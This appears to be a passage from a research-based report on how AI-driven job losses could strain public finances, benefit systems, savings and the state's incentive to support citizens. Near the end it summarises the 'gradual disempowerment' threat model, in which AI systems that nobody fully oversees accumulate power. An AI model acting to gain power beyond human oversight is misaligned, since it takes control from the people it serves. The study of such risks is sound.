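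The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* projects that the retirement fund's reserve will run out in 2032, after which incoming revenue would cover 78 per cent of benefits. If Congress merged the fund with the healthier disability fund, the reserve would last until 2034 and revenue would then cover about 83 per cent, falling to 65 per cent by 2100.

The 22 per cent cut does not depend on AI lay-offs, but lay-offs would deepen it. If taxable wages were 10 per cent lower than projected when the reserve ran out, the share of pensions that could be paid would fall from 78 per cent to about 70 per cent, because the amounts owed to people already retired would not fall with current wages.

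The cap on taxable pay would limit the loss of Social Security revenue if AI affected the best-paid workers first. A lawyer whose pay fell from $400,000 to $200,000 would pay much less income tax but the same Social Security tax. Pension funding would fall more if AI replaced large numbers of clerks, drivers and nurses.

### What happened in 2020

The pandemic is the best test of how the American system handles a wave of claims. In late March 2020 more than 6 million people filed new claims in a single week. The previous record, set in 1982, was 695,000. Unemployment reached almost 15 per cent in April.

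The Labor Department's figures show how much of the response came from emergency law (billions of dollars, except for the first row).

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People starting regular benefits (millions of first payments) | 5.1 | 29.7 | 8.9 |
| Regular state benefits | 26.9 | 125.3 | 61.3 |
| Benefits for self-employed and other uninsured workers | 0 | 55.4 | 74.1 |
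| Extra weeks for people who had reached the time limit | 0 | 10.5 | 79.3 |
| Flat weekly supplement | 0 | 275.5 | 162.8 |
| Administration | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

Congress created the last three kinds of benefit in the CARES Act, which passed the Senate without opposition and became law on 27 March, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Regular state benefits made up only about a fifth of what claimants received over the two pandemic years. Without the new law, self-employed people would have received nothing from the system, and many employees would have reached the time limit on their benefits during the first winter.

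States struggled to pay out the benefits Congress had approved. First payments rose almost sixfold in fiscal 2020, while administrative spending rose by less than 50 per cent. Under federal standards, states should make 87 per cent of first payments within two to three weeks, but for much of 2020 and 2021 they fell far short, and some claimants waited months. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's benefit computers still used. Congress had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but it settled on a flat top-up of $600 a week because many state systems could not calculate individual amounts. As a result, most claimants received more than they had earned at work.

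Even so, the money reached enough people to reduce poverty. The Census Bureau's broader poverty measure, which counts tax rebates and non-cash benefits, fell from nearly 12 per cent in 2019 to about 9 per cent in 2020. The bureau estimated that unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty and that one-off stimulus payments kept out 11.7 million. The official measure, which leaves out the stimulus payments, rose by about one percentage point. By 2022 the emergency programmes had ended, and the broader measure was back above 12 per cent.

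A rich government can support tens of millions of people within a few months, even through outdated agencies, as the United States did in 2020. But conditions that year were unusually favourable. Nearly four in five unemployed people that April were on temporary lay-off and expected to return to their jobs. The government could borrow for ten years at under 1 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent now. The pandemic was also an obvious cause, and it hit the whole country in the same fortnight. AI might displace accounts clerks one year and paralegals the next, with no sudden shock to prompt Congress to act, and those affected might need support for years rather than months.

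Paying claims quickly also allowed fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits paid. RealClearPolicy (2023) reported that the Labor Department thought this figure too high, and that the department's inspector general had put the loss at more than $76 billion. By spring 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent payments and had recovered $1.2 billion.

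The losses still affect policy. In June 2026 the Labor Department told states to tackle fraud or risk losing administrative funds, according to *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The department blamed outdated technology and weak identity checks, while California's governor blamed the first Trump administration's rushed distribution of the money. Withholding funds might push states to improve their checks, but it would also leave them with less money to replace the outdated technology.

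### AI-written claims and AI-assisted fraud

The fraudsters of 2020 did not have today's AI tools. ExecutiveGov's *SSA, Federal Partners Combatting Deepfake & AI-Driven Fraud* reports that Social Security Administration investigators have since seen criminals use deepfakes (realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance) to try to change the bank details the agency uses for payments. In Brazil, people have tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. There is no loss figure for either case, so it is unclear how much AI has added to benefit fraud.

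There is better evidence for a surge in genuine paperwork. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term "agentic flooding" for a rise in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service and that AI has made easier to submit. They collected 84 probable cases from 11 countries, nine of them in benefits and social protection. In 58 cases, officials attributed the surge to AI. Nearly all involved people using ordinary chatbots to write text that they then submitted by hand. The cases do not show how much of each increase AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT existed.

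Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and benefits, offer the most detailed record. In Hesse, new cases rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to 20,330, and were 46 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of the state's higher social court. Cases about basic income for jobseekers rose by 42 per cent in 2025. Urgent applications have grown fastest. They doubled in Lower Saxony from 1,495 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026), and more than doubled in Bavaria in the third quarter (Sonntagsblatt, *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI*).

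AI is probably the main reason for the jump in urgent applications, though the Hessian court also points to a weak economy and the rising cost of living. These courts charge claimants no fees and do not require a lawyer, and few lawyers will take such poorly paid cases. Claimants can upload a refusal letter to a chatbot and receive a long legal argument within minutes. Hamburg's justice minister described 80-page urgent applications where one or two pages would do, according to *Justizministerkonferenz in Hamburg*, a report in the German newspaper taz. Judges must read everything, including citations of rulings that do not exist.

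Urgent cases take priority, so ordinary ones wait longer. In Hesse, the average ordinary case took 20.7 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2024. The courts are strained but still some way from collapse. They received more new cases in 2016 than in 2025, and their backlog of 26,254 cases was well below the 36,108 of 2019. But if filings stayed at the level of early 2026, the courts would receive about 24,600 cases in 2026, nearly 5,000 more than they completed in 2025.

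Some of the extra claims have merit. In taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court, Christine Fuchsloch, says that some people who use AI win extra benefits or avoid a cut, though clearly not most of them. She calls easier access to the courts an opportunity as well as a problem.

Lay-offs would produce similar disputes with employers. The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on unfair dismissal, expects its workload to grow by over 70 per cent in the three years to the end of this financial year, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He sees AI as the main cause. He found that ChatGPT could draft a dismissal claim and witness statement in under ten minutes, though it invented some facts. The commission is already missing some of its targets for timely decisions.

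These surges came when employment was fairly ordinary. A wave of lay-offs would bring many more claims, and nearly every claimant would have a chatbot to help fill in the form and contest a refusal. Costs could rise even if every claim were honest, because many governments budget for only some eligible people to apply. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on past take-up.

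Fees, identity checks and limits on the number of applications can quickly stop a flood of claims, but they also deter poor people and those who struggle with computers. The heads of Germany's higher social courts have proposed a €15 fee for urgent applications. State justice ministers could not agree on it in November 2026 because it might also deter justified applications, and a working group will report in February. The social association VdK opposes court fees and suggests a page limit instead, according to Bindra, in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*. A page limit would save judges' time but would not reduce the number of cases.

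### How automated decisions have failed

An overwhelmed agency might let computers decide claims. Several governments have tried this to catch fraud, with bad results.

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a software system for its unemployment insurance, in 2013. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If no satisfactory reply arrived within about ten days, the software recorded fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value, and could seize wages and tax refunds to collect. Michigan later reviewed 22,427 decisions that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong. Around 40,000 people had faced false accusations over about two years, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement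 in 2022.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, miscalculated welfare debts. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the government took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the calculation produced a debt they did not owe. They then had to disprove it, often with payslips that were years old. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A settlement that year cancelled or refunded the debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

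In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the law and the software made each other's effects worse. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which parents to investigate, and the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials then applied the rules so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year of support, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The first estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the government later recognised considerably more. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

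These schemes relied on simple rules or statistical scores, and today's AI can read a payslip or detect that someone worked for only half the year. Better software would still make mistakes, and the share of flagged claims that were honest would depend on how common fraud was. Suppose a tool catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. Among a million claims with a fraud rate of 13 per cent, roughly GAO's estimate for the pandemic, it would flag 117,000 fraudulent claims and 17,400 honest ones. With a fraud rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims would be honest. An official who checks each flag before stopping payment could correct most of these errors. Michigan and Australia removed that check to save money, and a flood of claims would tempt other governments to do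 the same.

### How AI could speed up payment

Much of the work in a benefit office is checking records against rules, which computers do well when the records are good. Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, automatically receives the pay details that employers report to the tax authority. In the spring of 2020 about 1.5 million people claimed it in four weeks, several times the usual number, and the ministry reported paying roughly nine in ten new claimants in full and on time. Good data sped up payment, but the ministry also relaxed checks against fraud to pay people quickly, and overpayments rose from 9.4 to 14.5 per cent of spending.

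AI could ease that trade-off by checking documents and identities while the claimant waits. The Social Security Administration's inspectors already use it to detect fraud, and Brazil has improved its detection of forged medical certificates. Governments introduced AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, nearly always for a single step such as sorting or summarising. Next year, the German state of Baden-Württemberg will test an assistant that structures and summarises long court filings, though German law still requires a human to give the judgment. Adams, writing for the OECD, describes a wider move towards states filling in forms from their own records and telling people what they can claim.

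AI would also help claimants. The chatbots that people use to bring weak cases to German courts could have helped people in Michigan answer the questionnaire and appeal against a false accusation.

Most of these improvements need years of preparation, whereas a government can impose a fee or an in-person appointment within weeks. Schmitz and colleagues point out that shared data and digital identity systems require money, cooperation between agencies and often new laws. GAO reported that by July 2023 the Labor Department had allocated $1.4 billion to help American states improve their unemployment systems, but 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018 were still not fully in place. If a wave of lay-offs came soon, many states would process the claims on systems that the department still calls outdated.

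## What governments do when money runs short, and what happens to savings

A government that spends more than it collects usually borrows, and it cuts spending when lenders demand too much interest. After that, it can force savers to lend to it at low interest rates, create money, seize private assets or stop repaying its debts. In an economy enriched by AI, these harsher measures are most likely in the years when wages have fallen and new taxes are not yet in place.

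| Option | Who loses most | Which countries can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Future taxpayers, and owners of older bonds if interest rates rise | Those that lenders trust |
| Spending cuts | Pensioners, benefit claimants, public employees | All |
| Financial repression (capped interest rates, limits on moving money abroad) | Depositors, bondholders, members of pension funds | Those that can stop savings from leaving |
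| Printing money | Depositors, bondholders, people whose pensions do not rise with prices | Those that borrow in a currency they control |
| Confiscation | Owners of whatever asset the state picks | Those whose courts allow it, or cannot stop it |
| Default | Bondholders, then the banks and pension funds that hold the bonds | All, though mainly those that cannot print the currency they owe |

Shareholders suffer in a crisis too, but shares offer some protection against inflation that bank deposits don't, because companies can raise their prices. Governments also combine these options. In 2001, Argentina cut pensions in July, froze bank accounts in early December and defaulted before the end of the year.

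### Borrowing when growth and interest rates rise together

Whether a government can keep borrowing depends largely on two rates:

> change in debt ≈ (r − g) × debt + primary deficit

The average interest rate the government pays is r and the economy's growth rate is g, both including inflation. Suppose debt is 100 per cent of GDP and the primary deficit is 2 per cent. If r and g are both 4 per cent, debt rises by 2 percentage points of GDP a year. If AI lifts growth to 8 per cent and the interest rate to only 6, debt stays at 100 per cent of GDP. If the interest rate rises to 10 per cent instead, debt rises by 4 points a year, even though the economy is growing twice as fast.

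Growth can reduce a country's debt relative to GDP even while its government runs deficits. Staff at the International Monetary Fund projected in April that Japan's debt would fall from 206.5 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 192.8 per cent in 2031, despite a deficit every year. The United States is in a weaker position. With this year's deficit and debt, its growth rate would have to exceed the interest rate by about 2.5 percentage points to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy.

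AI might push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasts for 89, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

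The effect on public debt depends mainly on how much interest rates would rise. The argument relies on the Ramsey rule, a textbook formula in which the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate times a second number. That number measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, five extra percentage points of growth add five points to the interest rate, and the gap between the interest rate and growth does not change. If it is 2, they add ten points, and debt becomes harder to sustain. Economists disagree about the right value.

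There are also reasons to expect a smaller rise in interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new products worth waiting for, such as treatments that lengthen life, people may want to save for them. Dynan and colleagues add that foreigners might invest heavily in a booming economy, which would hold rates down, while the cost of building data centres and power stations would push them up.

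Bond prices give mixed evidence on whether investors expect transformative AI. In their original post on the subject, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Long-term rates have since risen. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that yields on US government bonds (the return that buyers get) fell around the release dates. The average fall exceeded a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around the releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

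Investors may have concluded that ordinary consumption would grow more slowly. They may have expected the gains to go to rich households, which save a lot and buy safe bonds. Or they may have thought that AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour the last one. They use official budget estimates in which productivity growth 0.1 points a year slower reduces federal revenue by $572 billion over a decade but reduces mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care, by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra half point a year would hold federal debt at about 124 per cent of GDP in 2055, compared with 172 per cent otherwise.

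That result depends on income tax revenue growing slightly faster than the economy as people move into higher tax brackets. It would weaken if the new income went to lightly taxed capital. Congress could also give the money away, as Kung and Paron say it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. They calculate that the primary balances projected for the next 30 years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so the $32 trillion that investors pay for federal debt depends entirely on what happens after 2055. Investors are implicitly relying on a later correction or on financial repression.

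Budget forecasters usually assume that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth, in which case growth does little to shrink a government's existing debt. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, but they attribute only 7 of those to the combined effect of a larger economy and higher rates on existing debt. If rates did not rise at all, debt would be a further 12 points lower.

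Interest costs could rise before tax revenue does, because lenders can raise rates as soon as they expect growth. Governments pay the higher rates when they replace maturing bonds. For the G7 countries and Spain, nearly 30 per cent of government debt falls due within a year, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). If debt equals 100 per cent of GDP, a three-point rise in rates on that portion adds about 0.9 per cent of GDP to the annual interest bill. That is about as much as European deficits rise in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, and it could happen before AI had replaced any workers.

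Something like this may have begun. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, report that the average ten-year government bond yield in the G7 countries rose by more than a percentage point between February and September, to its highest in nearly two decades. They treat high public debt as central, but also list expected growth from AI among the causes, along with an oil price shock, persistent inflation and strong demand for investment. They project that US interest payments will reach 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2031, on the IMF's measure, about as much as the country spends on Social Security.

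AI companies also compete with governments for lenders' money. The largest data-centre builders' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from under 1 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's October warning about bond markets. A fund manager quoted there does not think this borrowing is yet the main reason for higher yields. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) also lists among the risks to public debt a 20 per cent fall in US share prices after a correction in the value of AI companies.

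### Cutting what the state pays

Greece is the clearest recent case of a rich country cutting pensions under pressure from lenders. From 2010 its government cut them about a dozen times. Estimates of the total vary, but small pensions lost roughly 15 per cent and the largest more than 40 per cent. Greece still spent a larger share of GDP on pensions afterwards, because the economy shrank by about a quarter. In an AI transition output would be growing, so a cut of the same size should do far more to balance the budget.

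A state pension is a weaker legal claim than a government bond. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. A bondholder, by contrast, has a contract. This helps explain why governments cut pensions before they default, even though pensioners can vote and foreign bondholders cannot.

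A government short of money may save by not helping people who lose their jobs to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found AI could completely reverse the rise in US debt only if the government did not support displaced workers. A legislature worried about interest costs would be tempted every year to withhold that support.

### Holding savers' returns down, and printing money

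Between 1942 and 1951 the US Federal Reserve kept the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 per cent. Prices rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948. Someone who held such a bond over those three years and reinvested the interest lost about a fifth of its purchasing power, although the government paid every dollar it owed. Federal debt fell from its 1946 record to less than a quarter of GDP by the mid-1970s, helped also by growth and nearly balanced budgets.

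Financial repression works only if savers cannot easily move their money elsewhere. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all used it to pay for their industrialisation, and limited how much money people could take abroad. A government today could require banks and pension funds to hold more of its bonds, cap the interest on them and restrict foreign transfers. In an AI boom the cost to savers would be unusually high, because they would earn 2 or 3 per cent while shares in data centres and chipmakers might return many times that.

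Printing money is quicker. The central bank creates money and buys government bonds with it, so the government can keep paying pensions and salaries. If the supply of goods does not keep up, prices rise. After five years of 10 per cent inflation, €10,000 in an account that pays no interest buys only what about €6,200 bought before. Social Security payments rise with prices, so retired Americans would keep most of their pension's value as long as Congress kept that rule. Many private pensions are not adjusted for inflation.

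Inflation has become a less effective way to reduce debt. It hurts lenders who agreed to a fixed rate years ago, but those whose bonds mature this year will demand a higher rate to lend again. Governments that have moved towards short-term borrowing would therefore get only a few years of relief unless they also capped interest rates. But if AI pushed prices down, as RAND expects where AI companies compete hard, a central bank could create a good deal of money before inflation returned.

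Some governments do not have this option. Greece and Italy share the euro and cannot order the European Central Bank to buy their bonds. Argentina in 2001 owed dollars, which it could not print. A shortage of money turns into seizure or default most quickly in countries like these.

### Seizing assets and defaulting

| Case | What the government did | Effect on a saver |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933–34 | Made people sell their gold at $20.67 an ounce, then raised the official price to $35 | Someone who handed over $10,000 of gold missed a gain of about $6,900 |
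| Italy, 1992 | Took 0.6 per cent of bank deposits overnight | 60,000 lire from an account of 10 million |
| Argentina, 2001–02 | Limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, then converted dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar | $10,000 became 14,000 pesos, worth about $3,700 by mid-2002 |
| Greece, 2012 | Made private bondholders swap their bonds for new ones | A loss of 53.5 per cent of face value, and about three-quarters of market value |
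| Cyprus, 2013 | Turned 47.5 per cent of uninsured deposits at the largest bank into shares in it | €47,500 of a €200,000 account |

These losses differ greatly in size. Most Italians would have lost more to a few weeks of inflation than to the 1992 levy, but people remembered the levy for decades because it came without warning. The American gold order exempted $100 of gold per person and threatened up to ten years in prison for keeping the rest. Its main purpose was to let the government expand the money supply, and the Treasury kept the profit when the price of gold rose. Around the same time, Congress cancelled clauses promising repayment in gold, including those in the government's own bonds. In 1935 the Supreme Court, by a single vote, let the government avoid keeping that promise.

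Cyprus came close to breaking its promise to protect deposits below €100,000. The first rescue plan would have taken 6.75 per cent of them. Parliament rejected it with no votes in favour, and the final plan spared those deposits. Even so, banks stayed shut for nearly two weeks, and all depositors, insured or not, could then for a time withdraw only €300 a day.

Default also hurts people who never bought a bond. Greek pension funds lost billions of euros in the 2012 swap of government debt, and Greek banks needed a public rescue. Default cannot relieve all governments at once, because one country's debt is part of another's savings. Losses would fall most heavily on countries that have lent a lot abroad, such as Japan and Germany. Their residents would also tend to own more foreign shares, which might gain from AI, but the shareholders are often not the people who depend on the bonds.

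A government short of money during an AI transition would probably look for assets that are large, visible and hard to move. In 1992 those were bank deposits. This time they might be data centres and shares in the companies that own them, though a tax on those companies' unusual profits could make seizure unnecessary. Moody's, the credit rating agency, has warned that governments will have to manage heavy spending and debt before AI brings its gains, according to *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026). None of the cases in the table happened in a fast-growing economy, which is some reason to think that a rich country would stop at borrowing, cuts and inflation.

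### What deposit insurance and pension guarantees cover

Deposit insurance repays customers when a bank fails, up to $250,000 per person per bank in the United States (more for some combinations of accounts), €100,000 in the European Union and £120,000 in Britain. The American fund holds about 1.4 per cent of the deposits it insures. That is enough to cover the usual number of failures, and the Treasury backs the fund, so insured depositors can be fairly sure of getting their dollars back.

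Deposit insurance does not cover losses from inflation, a levy on deposits, a freeze on withdrawals or a forced conversion into another currency, which is how savers lost money in Italy and Argentina. It can also fail where banks are too big for the state to support. When Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, the national guarantee fund could not repay the British and Dutch customers of one online bank. The British and Dutch governments paid them instead, and a European court later ruled that Iceland had not been obliged to.

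Pension guarantees are narrower still. The US Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation takes over failed company schemes that promised a fixed pension. For single-employer schemes that failed in 2025, it pays up to about $89,000 a year to someone who retires at 65. For schemes shared by several employers, the limit is $12,870 a year after 30 years of work. The fund behind the shared schemes was on course to run out of money in about 2026, until Congress rescued the weakest schemes in 2021. Retirement accounts invested in shares have no such guarantee, and neither do state and city pensions. After Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, most of its retired civilian staff lost their yearly increases and 4.5 per cent of their pensions.

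All these schemes depend on failures coming one at a time. If AI ruined many employers in the same few years, the guarantee fund would lose its premium income just as claims arrived. The state would then have to decide whether to pay while its budget was under the same pressure as before.

### Whether ownership would survive large-scale automation

If machines did nearly all the work, people would live on what they owned or on what the state gave them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that owners of capital would then receive almost all income, and that wealth would become more and more unequal unless governments taxed it. They would prefer governments to do this by international agreement, because capital can move between countries. Dynan and colleagues contrast this with other economists' finding that capital's share of income might settle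 well below 100 per cent even if machines did almost everything.

Both views assume that the law would still protect a saver's shares. The argument for this is that the people who gained most from AI would need property law the most, and that courts enforce the rights of small and large shareholders under the same rules. Companies, banks and foreign investors would resist a government that began to ignore those rules.

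If most voters had no wages and a small group owned the machines, voters would have strong reason to take a larger share. Dynan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI company, who warns billionaires that if they do not support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Stable democracies have taken a great deal from owners before. West Germany charged a levy of half the value of people's assets as of 1948, payable over about 30 years. It used the money to compensate people who had lost homes and property in the war. In the later 1970s, Britain taxed the highest investment incomes at 98 per cent. In both countries, owners kept legal title to their assets and the courts stayed open.

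Small shareholders could also lose money without any change in the law. The majority shareholders of an AI company could sell it cheaply to another firm they control, or pay themselves large salaries in place of dividends. Laws that protect minority shareholders forbid the crude versions of this, but a small investor still has to notice it and prove it. AI can produce convincing false statements, news reports and legal documents at almost no cost, which could leave investors unable to tell whether their accounts are really empty or whom to sue.

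This is a serious problem for individuals, but the case that it threatens the whole system is weaker. Forged letters and false rumours were common long before computers, and societies dealt with them by creating registries, auditing firms and newspapers whose business depended on being trusted. Regulators and large pension funds can also check company accounts on behalf of small investors, and AI would make this cheaper. The danger is greatest if those institutions lose money or independence while fraud becomes more effective.

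Assets held abroad are less secure than assets held at home. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia stopped many western investors from selling their Russian shares. A country without its own AI companies could try to live on shares in American ones, but those shares would be worth only what the American government let foreigners collect.

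Most savers are more likely to lose part of their savings than all of them, and a partial loss matters less if their assets have grown. Suppose $50,000 in shares rises tenfold during an AI boom and the government then takes 80 per cent of the gain. The owner still has $140,000. Someone who kept the same sum in a bank account while prices rose faster than capped interest would end up poorer than at the start, even though nobody had seized anything. Inflation and financial repression therefore threaten small savers more than an open attack on property does. A government can begin them while most people still have jobs, whereas a majority with nothing to lose from weaker property rights would exist only if AI had replaced most paid work.

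## Whether governments would still have reason to support their citizens

A government could have plenty of money and still stop supporting people it no longer needed. Several writers on AI argue that states look after their citizens largely because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers, and that transformative AI would end this dependence. Oil-rich states are the closest real test, because their governments can live on a resource that few people work to produce. Some of these states neglect their people, while others pay very generous benefits. The difference seems to depend on whether citizens can remove or frighten their rulers, so the argument depends on whether citizens would keep that ability after transformative AI.

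### The argument from dependence

A modern state needs people to run its economy, pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. People can refuse by striking, emigrating, hiding income or deserting, so rulers have to offer them something in return. Many public services also pay for themselves. Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, who earns $15,000 a year more as a result. The government would collect an extra $210,000 in tax over a 40-year career, at a rate of 35 per cent.

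If AI did nearly all the work, public spending on a child would not raise the child's later earnings, so the government would get nothing back, and workers could not halt production by striking. If AI also did the government's administrative work and guarded its borders, the government would not need its citizens' cooperation, and would support them only if the people in charge wanted to.

Drago and Laine (2025) call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse" and apply it to companies as well as states. Technology firms offer free meals and laundry because skilled workers might otherwise leave for a competitor. A firm that earned its money from AI would have no such reason to offer them, and a state that taxed such firms would get no return from spending on schools, wages or welfare for the unemployed. Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers,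 but doubt that anyone would still have a reason to fund the schools. In their default scenario, most people would depend, at best, on the charity of the powerful.

Laine made an earlier version of the argument in an essay on capital, which became a chapter of the book. It is less concerned with poverty, and argues that rich people today find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results because they have to find talented people and persuade them to help. Once AI could do the work, money would buy results directly, and whoever owned capital at that point would keep their advantage. A government could still pay everyone a comfortable income, but people could no longer rise through their own work, and they would have no way to make the government keep paying.

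Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower and less deliberate process. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, because an institution that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive, trained and reasonably willing. They think implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

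In one account, governments would hand work to AI for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs or fear of falling behind a rival state. The state would then depend less on taxpayers who fund it, soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and officials and judges who use discretion in applying the law. This could happen without anyone intending harm or any AI system disobeying. Companies that profited from automation would spend some of the profit on lobbying for more of it, so as people lost influence in the economy, they would also lose influence over the state.

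| | Laine's essay | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | The chance to rise through work | Their value to states and firms | Influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Who holds power afterwards | Owners of capital | Governments and companies that control AI | Increasingly, AI systems that nobody fully oversees |
| What happens to support | Could be generous, but depends on goodwill | Falls by default | Could stay high for years; at worst, people cannot meet basic needs |

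These differences affect which warning signs to look for. If Drago and Laine are right, the first sign would be cuts to schools and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, in which crime falls, services improve and benefits may rise while elections affect less and less of what the state does. Pensioners in such a country would have no reason to complain until the government decided to cut their support.

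### Whether being needed gave people power

The historical claim behind all three versions is that states became generous because they needed their people. History supports part of it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, even though the new voters were likely to tax them. When the poor threatened to revolt, elites could promise help, but the promise was not believable because they could break it once the threat faded. Extending the vote solved this by giving the poor a lasting say over taxes. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots in several towns, and the Act of 1867 followed mass demonstrations in London.

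On this account, people won the vote because rulers feared revolt, and their usefulness as workers helped only indirectly, by bringing them together in towns and factories where they could organise. Older history shows that being needed gave people power only where they could also refuse to work, move away or fight. Feudal lords depended entirely on peasants, and slave owners on slaves, but this alone did little for the peasants or slaves. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labour became scarce across the continent. Peasants in England gradually gained higher wages and freedom, while over the following centuries landowners in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land more tightly.

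War is the other common explanation. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes on the rich in 20 countries over two centuries and found that the large increases came mainly in countries that raised mass armies, where people who had sent their sons to fight demanded that the wealthy pay too. In Britain, most working-class men who still lacked the vote got it in 1918, and the National Health Service opened three years after the Second World War ended. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) attributes the British welfare state to wartime mobilisation, organised labour and a population that refused to go back to pre-war conditions. It describes the American New Deal of the 1930s as a response to strikes and to popular movements that demanded something more radical.

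The need for mass armies cannot fully explain why governments support their citizens. Germany introduced health insurance, accident insurance and pensions in peacetime, between 1883 and 1889, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare states. Social spending in rich countries more than doubled as a share of GDP between 1960 and 2000, even though Britain, the United States and several others stopped drafting soldiers during those years.

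Support can therefore hold up when a state needs its citizens less, at least where people can still vote and organise. But states could not do without workers and taxpayers at any point in that period, so it offers little evidence of how a state would act if it did not need its people at all.

### How much labour AI would have to replace

It would take far more automation to undermine governments' incentive to support their citizens than to cause budget problems. At the average European tax rates that Bastani and colleagues estimate, the labour share would have to fall from 52 per cent to about 35 per cent before taxes on capital raised as much as taxes on work. Until then, governments would have a strong financial interest in their citizens' wages.

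Drago and Laine suggest watching where the state's money comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The United States raises about two-thirds of its federal revenue from taxes on labour, by RAND's estimate, so its government is still far from being able to ignore wages.

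Strikes could lose their force before AI can replace whole workforces. When some 11,000 American air traffic controllers refused to end an illegal strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed them and kept most flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined in. The government only needed enough stand-ins to cover for the strikers, and capable AI could supply stand-ins for many occupations at once.

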